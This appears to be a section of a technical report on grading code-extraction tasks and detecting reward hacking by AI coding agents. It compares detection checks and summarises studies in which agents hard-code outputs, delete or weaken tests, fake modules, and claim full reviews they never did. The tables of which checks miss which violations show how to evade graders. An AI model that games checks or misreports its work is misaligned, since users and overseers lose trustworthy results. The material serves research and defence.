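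*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a multi-stage audit of agents that wrote programs for solving logic problems. The audit checked whether any agent had used the internet or included someone else's solver. A script searched the agents' commands for words connected with network access, such as `curl`. GPT-5.6 Luna then read the transcripts, using the matching excerpts as leads, and a separate analysis covered the code. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided whether each flagged run had broken the rules. In the first round, the transcript review and the code analysis each flagged four runs, with one run flagged by both.

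### Syntax-tree inspection

A text search treats a program as a string of characters, so it can mistake a comment for code. Before Python runs a file, it turns the text into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of each statement fit together. These are simplified trees for the correct last line of `gross` and the hard-coded one:

```
return round(value, 2)        return 60.0

Return                        Return
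  Call                          Constant 60.0
    Name round
    Name value
    Constant 2
```

The tree leaves out spacing and comments. Python's `ast` module builds it without running the program, so a grader can inspect a file safely. The following code checks whether a function differs from the original only by deleted statements:

```python
import ast

def body(source, name):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
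        if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef) and node.name == name:
            return [ast.dump(statement) for statement in node.body]

def only_deletions(new, old):
    rest = iter(old)
    return all(statement in rest for statement in new)
```

The first function lists the statements in a function's body. The second goes through the original list once, looking for each statement of the new version in turn, so the order has to match. It accepts the faithful `gross`, which lacks only the final `return value`. It rejects the version that calculates the price and then returns 60.0, because the `if` block has changed.

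This check also catches the swapped discount and delivery lines, which Gistify's measures miss. A fuller version would apply the same test inside each block and compare function and class headers. It would then detect that the flask class `ConfigAttribute` had lost its parent class.

The grader also uses trees to find unused imports, such as the shop's `import json`, and to count whole statements rather than lines, so that a statement spread over five lines doesn't lower the line execution rate.

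A syntax tree doesn't show what the code does when it runs. If a program builds a piece of code as text and then executes it, the tree contains only the text. Comparing syntax trees also raises false alarms when the model had to rename a function or shorten `shop.rates.rate(country)` to `rate(country)`, unless the grader allows for such changes.

### Which checks catch which violations

The two tables below show the results of seven checks on versions of the shop. The clean run uses the restored test. "Lines run" and "lines copied" flag a file if either rate is below 100 per cent. The held-out inputs are a British price of 0.333 and a German price of 10. The syntax-tree check flags changed or reordered statements, unused imports, and imports from `shop`. The original-trace check flags any copied statement that did not run in the original.

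| Violation | Clean run | Lines run | Lines copied | Module origins | Held-out inputs | Syntax tree | Original trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `RATES` left out | caught | – | missed | – | – | missed | missed |
| `rate` imported from `shop` | caught | – | missed | – | – | caught | missed |
| Plain inlining | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Only `import json` left in | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught | missed |
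| Faked `shop.rates` | missed | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| `gross` only returns 60.0 | missed | missed | caught | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| `gross` computes the price, then returns 60.0 | missed | missed | caught | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| Calculation rewritten correctly | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Rounding step deleted, `return value` kept | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught | missed | caught |
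| Assertion weakened, other code correct | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught | missed |

A dash means that the file crashes before the check can run. No check catches all ten violations. The clean run, the syntax tree and the original trace catch all of them together, but they also flag some faithful files:

| Faithful file | Check that wrongly flags it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `rate` renamed because another module uses the name | lines copied, syntax tree | the original has no function with the new name |
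| Contains a `yield` that never runs but is needed | lines run, original trace | both checks treat a line that doesn't run as unnecessary |
| The original test registers its own stand-in module | module origins | the stand-in has no file |
| Prints the time of each sale | clean run, if pytest shows printed output | the time differs between runs |
| Tried with rounding switched off | held-out inputs | the input leaves the original path |

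The held-out inputs are useful even when another check has already flagged the file. If the tree comparison flags a renamed function and every held-out price is right, the renaming is probably harmless. If the prices are wrong, the reviewer knows which function to read first.

### A syntax-tree detector for puzzles

One detector, about 300 lines of code, uses only syntax trees. It checks answers to short Python puzzles, each of which has a function that tests the answer. Some models make that function accept a wrong answer, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to everything. The detector flags changes to the testing function, to imported modules and to Python's built-in functions, as well as classes that redefine operations such as equality. It also follows renamed variables, so giving a module a second name doesn't hide a change to it.

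The detector classified all 70 cheating answers and all 26 honest ones correctly, but its developers had refined it on hand-labelled examples of this kind, so these 96 answers are not an independent test. Even if they were, a detector with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11 per cent could plausibly raise no false alarms on 26 honest answers.

The detector would also need changes to work well for extraction. Real libraries such as requests often redefine equality for good reasons, so a grader should flag a redefinition only if the original code doesn't contain it. The detector also doesn't look for hard-coded answers, because a constant can be a good solution to a puzzle.

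### EvilGenie

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) make the best direct comparison of detection methods. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, the visible test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit all of these files. The researchers held back 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

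Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. These are the shares of submissions that showed each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Codex with GPT-5 (%) | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 (%) | Gemini CLI with 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Changed test files, clear problems | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
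| Partial method that suits the tests, clear problems | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Deleted test files after passing, clear problems | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Hard-coded answers, nine ambiguous problems | 44.4 | 33.3 | 22.2 |

Claude Code's partial methods included a program that tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues class these methods as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking. The figures for ambiguous problems represent only four, three and two submissions.

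They compared three detection methods and reviewed flagged submissions by hand:

- Held-out tests flagged 14 submissions that had passed every visible test. Seven were reward hacking and three were partial methods. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case.
- File-edit detection flagged six Gemini runs. In five, the agent had deleted the test files after its program passed. In the sixth, it had changed the test script and removed the time limit, but its solution was correct anyway.
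- A model judge read the problem and the final program. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking.

Held-out tests added little to this judge. Whenever a program failed only the held-out tests and GPT-5 judged it legitimate, the human reviewers agreed. The tests also missed three of Claude Code's partial methods, which passed every visible and held-out test. At least two of Claude Code's three attempts at hard-coding on clear problems failed the visible tests, so a grader that checks only passing programs would miss them.

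Across all 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and missed two of the 12 cases of reward hacking (16.7 per cent). The paper's tables of behaviour show only 11 cases for these two agents, which would make the miss rate 18 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2 to almost 50 per cent. People did not check most of the submissions that no method had flagged, so some cases may be missing from the count.

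A low false-alarm rate can still produce many mistaken accusations when cheating is rare. GPT-5 flagged 12 submissions, three of them wrongly.

Held-out inputs should be more useful for extraction than they were in EvilGenie, where a program could fail them because the problem was hard, even if the model hadn't cheated. An extracted file that gives a different answer from the original code on the same path is unfaithful whether the model cheated or made a mistake, so the grader doesn't have to distinguish the two.

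### Model judges in 2026

Contest programs are easy to judge because they are short and self-contained. On the larger bug fixes in ImpossibleBench, model monitors missed many of the solutions that passed the tests but broke the instructions. More recent work shows that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the model and the question. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier studies of model judges in software engineering.

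In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. The models often rejected programs labelled correct, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, checked the benchmark's labels, and found that many of the programs labelled correct were faulty.

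| Judges and labels | Prompt | Correct programs rejected (%) | Faulty programs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | verdict only | 41.9 | 11.5 |
| | explain and fix | 60.7 | 7.9 |
| Farrag, labels checked against stronger tests | verdict only | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| | explain and fix | 16.0 | 0.8 |
| Farrag, labels also checked against the requirements | verdict only | 3.7 | 1.0 |
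| | explain and fix | 5.9 | 0.8 |

Farrag calculated the averages for the original experiment. In that paper, a "false positive" is a faulty program that the judge accepts, while in EvilGenie it is an honest program that the judge flags. Correcting the labels lowered the figure from 16.0 to 5.9 per cent, with the same judges and prompt. Counterexamples confirmed that 39 more of the programs the judges had rejected were faulty, and in 29 cases a judge had already named the defect.

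The judges also differed widely in how often they rejected correct programs. With the verdict-only prompt and the labels checked against stronger tests, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8 per cent of them and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9 per cent. Showing the judges the results of running the program on the requirement's own examples lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points.

When the judges rejected a correct program and offered a new version, 17.5 per cent of the new versions failed the tests or did not run. A grader should therefore use a judge's verdict and reasons but never apply the judge's edits.

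Suppose 100 extracted files include ten unfaithful ones. A judge with the lowest explain-and-fix error rates in the table would flag about ten unfaithful files and five faithful ones. No one has shown that these rates carry over to extraction, where the judge has to decide whether code was copied rather than whether it meets a written requirement.

Judging whether an agent cheated over a long piece of work is harder. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 work records, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records and three engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it read one record at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several.

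These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for cheating and honest records, although the paper sometimes describes them as the share of cheating that the judge found. Flipping a coin would score about 50 per cent on a set with this mix, so either the judges did very badly on single records or the calculation differs from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 was never wrong when it flagged a record, but it missed most of the cheating.

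Judges commonly missed cases because they trusted a user who had accepted the result, excused an agent that had openly described its shortcut, or attributed the shortcut to poor engineering. Excusing described shortcuts matters for extraction because models sometimes explain their changes in the code, as in the pylint file, where the model labeled a function a "minimal version". A grader could remove comments and descriptions before a judge reads the file.

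Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6 per cent of runs. On a set of 25 cases with human labels, each model matched the human label in 19. The two models agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, and were both wrong in five of those 23. The error rate over all runs is probably much lower, because the 25 cases were chosen to be difficult.

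### An average or a gate for each rule

A single score is convenient for ranking models, but a high mark on one rule can make up for a violation of another. These are the averages of Gistify's three measures for several versions of the shop:

| File | Execution fidelity (%) | Line execution (%) | Line existence (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Computes the price, then returns 60.0 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 96 |
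| Plain inlining | 100 | 75 | 100 | 92 |
| Faithful, with `rate` renamed to avoid a clash | 100 | 100 | 67 | 89 |
| Faked `shop.rates` | 100 | 100 | 58 | 86 |

The hard-coded file ranks second, ahead of a file whose only fault is unused code and another with no faults. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because the line existence rate doesn't distinguish a harmless new line from one that replaces the whole calculation.

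Lee and colleagues avoid this by reporting the three measures separately, but each published rate is still an average over many files. A line existence rate of 70 per cent could mean that every file contains some new lines, or that most files are perfect copies and the rest are invented.

If a grader has a gate for each rule, a file must pass all of them, and the grader reports which ones it failed. The hard-coded shop file fails the ban on hard-coded outputs, so it fails overall despite its perfect line execution rate. For a group of files, the grader can report the share that passed every gate and the number that failed each one.

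False alarms add up when a file must pass every check. If seven checks each wrongly flagged 3 per cent of faithful files, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 19 per cent of faithful files would fail at least one. The grader therefore needs a third outcome, review, besides pass and fail. It can reject a file immediately for a crash or a wrong held-out price, as long as the original gives stable results. It should send a file for review if a line has no match or a module has no file, because both can have innocent explanations.

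### "It passes every check, so it is faithful"

This conclusion depends on four premises.

1. **The checks really ran.** In the benchmark that Farrag audited, one set of tests defined its assertions inside a function and never called it. Any program that loaded without an error passed, including 252 faulty ones. Once Farrag called the assertions, none of the 252 passed.

2. **There is a check for every rule.** Gistify's measures have no check for unused imports. They can't check the ban on running the code either, but that doesn't affect whether the finished file is faithful.

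3. **Each check catches every violation of its rule.** The tables for the shop show otherwise, and so does *TestJack*. Its auditing system looked at 4,487 submissions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For 1,545 of them, or 34.4 per cent, it found a further test that the reference solution passed and the submission failed. A second model had to confirm that the task really required the tested behaviour. The share ranged from 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6 per cent on SWE-Marathon, so the quality of the original tests matters a great deal.

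4. **Nobody chose the file because it passed.** If an agent can submit repeatedly and see the results, it may keep changing the code until it reaches a version that the checks happen to miss. SpecBench's table-based C compiler won in a similar way. Keeping the held-out inputs secret and limiting the number of attempts makes this less likely.

The argument is stronger for extraction than for most programming tasks. A grader can compare every statement with the original and look up whether it ran, and neither check depends on guessing which inputs might matter. If a file passes both checks and behaves correctly, its remaining faults are mostly deletions that the test and the held-out inputs did not reveal, and the reviewer's list of missing statements covers those.

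Passing every check therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the file contains none of the violations the grader reliably catches. Someone has to test the grader to find out which violations those are.

### Testing the grader

The fault in the benchmark's tests was simple. In the shop, it would look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(50, "uk") == 60.0
```

Anyone who had given this grader one wrong program would have noticed that nothing calls `check`. A fuller test works as follows:

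1. Collect files known to be faithful. People can make them by hand or carefully check ones made from a trace. Include awkward cases, such as a forced renaming, a test with its own mocks and a test that should fail.
2. Copy each file and plant one violation in the copy, changing nothing else.
3. Run both versions through the whole grader. The faithful file should pass, and the copy should fail at the expected check.
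4. Record the results separately for each kind of violation, because a good overall rate can hide one kind that always gets through.
5. Keep some files and violations away from the people who adjust the grader, and use them for the final measurement.

Another useful test is to submit an empty file, which the grader should always fail. *TestJack* applies the same idea to bug fixes by running the benchmark's tests on an unfixed copy of the repository. A test that passes there can't show whether the submission fixed the bug.

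Faithful files reveal the opposite fault, where the grader rejects correct programs. The original experiment's software counted Python's startup time towards each program's time limit. As a result, many correct programs failed their own tests on Farrag's busy computer. In a trial run of the new experiment, a wrong function name made the software report that no program from one benchmark could load. Farrag corrected the name before the main run.

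The violation has to be the only difference between the two versions, or the result is hard to interpret. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own deliberately weak checker, and there is also one secure checker. A program that passes the weak checker but fails the secure one may have used the exploit. However, EleutherAI found that many such programs were honest attempts with bugs the weak tests had missed.

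A model judge needs the same kind of test before anyone relies on its verdicts. Farrag used judges to decide whether an explanation had identified the real defect in a program, and tested them on 60 easy cases and 60 harder ones. The easy cases included explanations taken from a different task. Half of the harder cases had genuine explanations, and the other half had explanations rewritten to blame an unchanged line of the same program. The judges classified all 120 cases correctly. For extraction, the harder cases could be pairs of files with one new line each, where one line is a forced renaming and the other returns a constant.

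The number of planted violations limits what a perfect result can show. If the grader catches all 20 examples of one kind, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. With 100 examples, that upper limit falls to about 3 per cent. Both figures assume the planted violations resemble the ones models produce. People tend to plant violations they have already thought of, so the set should also include real failures from earlier runs, such as the faked requests package and the flask class without its parent.

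## Mistakes, shortcuts and instructions not to cheat

A grader can reject an extracted file for breaking a rule without knowing why the model broke it. Preventing further violations is harder because the remedy depends on the cause. A warning against cheating won't help a model that can't follow the code, and a better search tool may not help one that has learned to write down the expected answer.

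### Four causes of a violation

- Inability: the model tries to follow the rules and fails. In the shop, it might leave out `RATES` because it missed that `rate` uses the table.
- Misreading: the model understands a rule differently from the person who wrote it. It might keep `import json` because rule 4, read literally, tells it to leave standard-library imports alone.
- Habit: the model writes what such files usually contain. Many Python scripts end with a main block, which begins `if __name__ == "__main__":` and runs only when someone starts the file directly. A model may add one without considering whether this file needs it.
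- Knowing shortcut: the model takes in the rule and breaks it anyway in order to pass. "Knowing" implies nothing about consciousness here. It means that the rule appears in the model's work, for example in its written reasoning, before the violation.

The same code can have different causes. A model might write `return 60.0` because it couldn't work out the calculation, because it took "minimal" to mean the shortest possible file, because its training had rewarded such answers, or because it noticed the ban on hard-coded outputs and ignored it.

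Models can have habits that don't help them pass tests. In one experiment, researchers gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed in the code. The agents should have left the code alone, but even leading models sometimes changed it.

### Telling the causes apart

The finished code shows which rule the model broke, and comments in the code sometimes hint at why. The work record, a log of everything the model read, wrote and ran, usually shows more. If the model never opened `rates.py`, a missing tax table is probably an oversight. If it copied the real calculation, saw the test fail twice and then hard-coded 60.0, it took the shortcut after failing to pass the test honestly.

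Researchers can also change the conditions and run the task many times. They can restate the rule in plainer words, or make the task easier and leave the rules as they are. The four causes should respond differently:

| Cause | Likely sign in the work record | Rule restated | Task made easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | honest attempts that fail | little change | fewer violations |
| Misreading | a wrong account of the rule | fewer violations | little change |
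| Habit | no mention of the rule | fewer violations if the wording names the habit | little change |
| Knowing shortcut | the rule, then the violation | fewer violations, or different ones | fewer violations |

These are tendencies, so they are better evidence about a hundred files than about one. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what led to its answer, so if it doesn't mention a rule, that doesn't prove the model overlooked it.

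An agent that has taken no shortcuts can still make a mistake and confidently call the faulty file correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the one before. The agents completed 95 per cent of requests given singly but 51 per cent of those given in chains. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. When Gupta asked them whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

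### "Cheat" and the main block in Gistify

Lee and colleagues put "cheat" in quotation marks when they describe the model that faked the requests package. This caution is appropriate because the evidence is only part of one finished file. The model's comments describe a "minimal in-memory" package that holds "only what's needed" for the test's imports. The model may have been clumsily trying to keep the file small, as rule 2 requires, or it may have knowingly taken a shortcut, since describing a forbidden change in a comment doesn't make it allowed. A record of the model's work would show whether it had considered copying the code into the file, as the prompt required.

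Lee and colleagues hypothesize that the main block is due to familiarity with projects that use one, but two details suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

One is a comment above a test that a model had turned into a script. It begins with "Reproduce", followed by the test's full name. The prompt asks for a file that reproduces the original run, and the model may have misread this as asking for a script that repeats the test's steps.

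Missing test functions were the main source of error for the GPT-5 models specifically in SWE-agent. If this is a habit from training, it should appear in other set-ups too, unless something in SWE-agent's tools or instructions triggers it.

A simple experiment would be to add a sentence to the prompt saying that pytest will run the file and that the model should not write a main block. If the main blocks disappeared, habit or misreading would be the likely cause. If the files still failed for other reasons, the models had also struggled with the code.

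Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded more often when Lee and colleagues put the test function in the prompt, which made the task easier without changing the rules. A good part of its failures therefore probably occurred because it couldn't do the task.

### How training can teach a shortcut

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on whether the tests pass.

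One common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times, a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. One attempt uses a shortcut that passes. The training signal for an attempt is its score minus the average:

| The 15 honest attempts | Average score | Shortcut | Each honest pass | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
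| all fail | 0.06 | +0.94 | – | −0.06 |
| 7 pass, 8 fail | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| all pass | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces the shortcut most on problems that the model can't solve honestly, and not at all on problems that it always solves. Many versions of the method also divide by the spread of the scores, which widens the gap between the first two rows. The signal applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces the forbidden step along with the rest of it.

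This happened in a controlled experiment with Qwen 3 4B, a small model. Researchers trained it on programming puzzles in an environment with a deliberate flaw that let an answer pass without solving the puzzle. Before training, the model used the flaw or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It learned to use the flaw after about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79 per cent of its answers to test problems passed only because of the flaw. When they trained the same model on the same puzzles without the flaw, the rate stayed near zero, so the flaw caused the behaviour.

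In another 14 per cent of its answers, the trained model solved the puzzle correctly but also tried to use the flaw, although this gained it nothing. Using the flaw had started as a way to pass and become close to a habit, so habits and knowing shortcuts are less distinct than the four causes suggest.

The model might have simply misunderstood what the check was for, so the researchers explained this more fully in the prompt for one further run. The model still learned the exploit, but used it in only about 21 per cent of its answers.

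Detecting the exploit during training helped, and penalising the caught answers reduced it more than discarding them. With a perfect detector, the final exploit rate was about zero with penalties and 0.9 per cent with discarding. Across all the detectors, including inaccurate ones, the exploit took hold in one run with penalties and four with discarding. Penalties teach the model to avoid the exploit, but it learns nothing from a discarded answer. However, penalties based on a poor detector also punished honest answers, which slowed the model's learning of the real task.

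The experiment used one small model and one planted flaw, so its percentages don't carry over to commercial models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

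Extraction can create the same conflict. The user wants the original code, but a grader that only runs the test would accept `return 60.0`. However, Højmark and colleagues had to teach the models what each party wanted, and they studied versions other than the o3 that the public used. Their result describes a direction that training can take, but it doesn't measure how often a released model cheats.

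Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader will accept can help with nearly every task, while knowing how pylint finds a package helps with only a few. Adding more kinds of task might therefore make shortcuts more common unless the graders catch them.

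Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for signs of such training in finished models. Nine models attempted 20 tasks from three large software projects, three times each. Gui had removed the existing solutions from the environment, but nearly every model searched for one, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. More models tended to search when the tasks were harder.

Gui calls this a shortcut that the models learned in training environments containing the answers. This explanation fits the table above, but Gui had no access to the models' training and could not test it. Gui also doesn't mention any instruction against looking for an existing solution, so some models may have considered it acceptable. Whether an action is suspicious also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged actions came in a task about a faulty build system, and Gui judges that they were an ordinary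 part of the repair.

### Telling a model not to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether a prompt can stop models from cheating on security exercises. Each of 22 models attempted 23 exercises under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first prompt, the baseline, contained no restrictions. The second told the model to solve the exercise legitimately and named some forbidden methods. The third and harshest named more forbidden methods, said that the evaluation was monitored, and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure even if the answer was right. A model judge and a search program checked every record, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

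Models cheated or tried to cheat in 33.0 per cent of runs with the baseline prompt and 8.5 per cent with the harshest one. Eight models still passed at least one exercise by cheating, and part of the remaining cheating shifted from one forbidden method to another.

Four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. A prompt that lists forbidden methods may draw a model's attention to them, but chance could also explain some of these increases. Each model attempted each exercise only once per prompt, so the result of one run changes its cheating rate by more than four percentage points.

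The drop from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent probably has more than one cause. The baseline prompt didn't forbid the methods that Kouremetis counts as cheating, so some models may have stopped simply because they learned the rule. The 8.5 per cent is better evidence that models knowingly took shortcuts, since those models had been told the rule. The clearest evidence comes from cases Kouremetis recorded in which a model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

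The study supports stating the rules and naming the forbidden methods. Audits that Gui cites point the same way, and strict wording also lowered cheating on ImpossibleBench's puzzles. But the results carry over to code transformation only in part:

- Gistify's prompt already bans stubs, hard-coded outputs and simplified tests, so its published results correspond to the second prompt, not the first. Lee and colleagues did not run the task without the ban, so nobody knows how much it helped.
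- A warning can discourage `return 60.0`, but it can't tell the model that a flask class needs its parent. For mistakes like that, instructions on how to do the work are more promising, such as the reading instructions that led Claude Sonnet 4 to copy more of its lines.
- The harshest prompt said that someone was watching. A model that behaves better for this reason may not do so in everyday work.

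Someone could repeat the comparison on Gistify with rule 5 removed, with it as published, and with a warning of automatic failure added. They would need to count each type of violation separately. If hard-coded outputs became less common but missing classes did not, that would support treating hard-coded outputs as shortcuts and missing classes as mistakes.

### Reporting a failure

A model that can't produce a faithful file has an alternative to a shortcut, which is to hand over what it has and describe what is wrong. For the shop, such a report might read:

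```
concise.py still imports rate from shop.rates, so it does not run alone.
The test passes when the shop folder is present.
All other lines are copied from the original.
```

If the model says which rule its file breaks, the user can fix it in a minute. Under Gistify's prompt, the model can't do this because it may return only the contents of `concise.py`, with no analysis or commentary. If it can't finish the task, it can submit a broken file, submit nothing or break a rule. Some models make good use of an honest alternative, as GPT-5 did in ImpossibleBench when it could ask for human help.

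In everyday use, agents normally do write a report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own staff. A model judge checked them for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

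In one session, the agent had to update a project's tests after a feature was removed. It couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted the test and mentioned the deletion in its reasoning. Its summary to the user announced "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick and listed 16 converted tests in that file, but left out the deleted one. The finished code alone would show only that a test was missing. The work record shows that the agent had the information about the deletion when it wrote the summary.

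The judge found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own sessions. The two groups differ in their users, tasks and models, so the gap has no single clear cause. The rates probably leave out many milder cases, because Transluce designed the judge to avoid false alarms about severe ones.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) also used SWE-chat, but started with reports that the agents later admitted were wrong. Overstated success was the most common problem. Correcting such a report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded work. This method misses false reports that nobody questioned.

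### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, compares an agent's report with the record of its work. If the agent claims to have read a file it never opened, the claim is false whether it came from a mistake or a shortcut.

Twelve models reviewed collections of code or documents in five scenarios. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and the files were small enough to fit in every model's context window. A program counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to that file. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs.

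In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading. The agent either claimed a full review or left the gap unmentioned. These are the results for four of the models and for all twelve:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap (%) | Left it out (%) | Claimed a full review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35.0 | 13.3 | 51.7 |
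| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3.8 | 39.7 | 56.4 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 52.8 |

Smyth and colleagues planted faults in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4 per cent of the faults, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8 per cent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

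These rates are far higher than Transluce's because they come from long, tedious reviews that the researchers designed to be demanding. Simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers also used Claude Opus as the test subject for most of the design work, which may have made the scenarios harder for that family of models.

Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of files read but did not make their reports more honest. When a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100 per cent of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

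Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could cause this. A grader that sees only the final report may prefer a confident one, so an agent that admits a gap scores lower. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. They test neither explanation, but they cite OpenAI's view of why o3 said it had done things that it hadn't, which is that graders in training gave high scores to work that only looked successful. The company then trained models on tasks that can't be done and rewarded them for admitting it. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs, though they might have done worse without that training.

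Extraction tasks are well suited to requiring honest reports of failure, because a grader can check nearly every claim in them. It can run the file in an empty folder to check that it runs alone, and compare it with the original line by line to check that the code was copied. It could then score a rule violation that the model reported above one that it didn't. A reported failure would still have to score well below a faithful file, or a model in training might learn to give up early and apologise.
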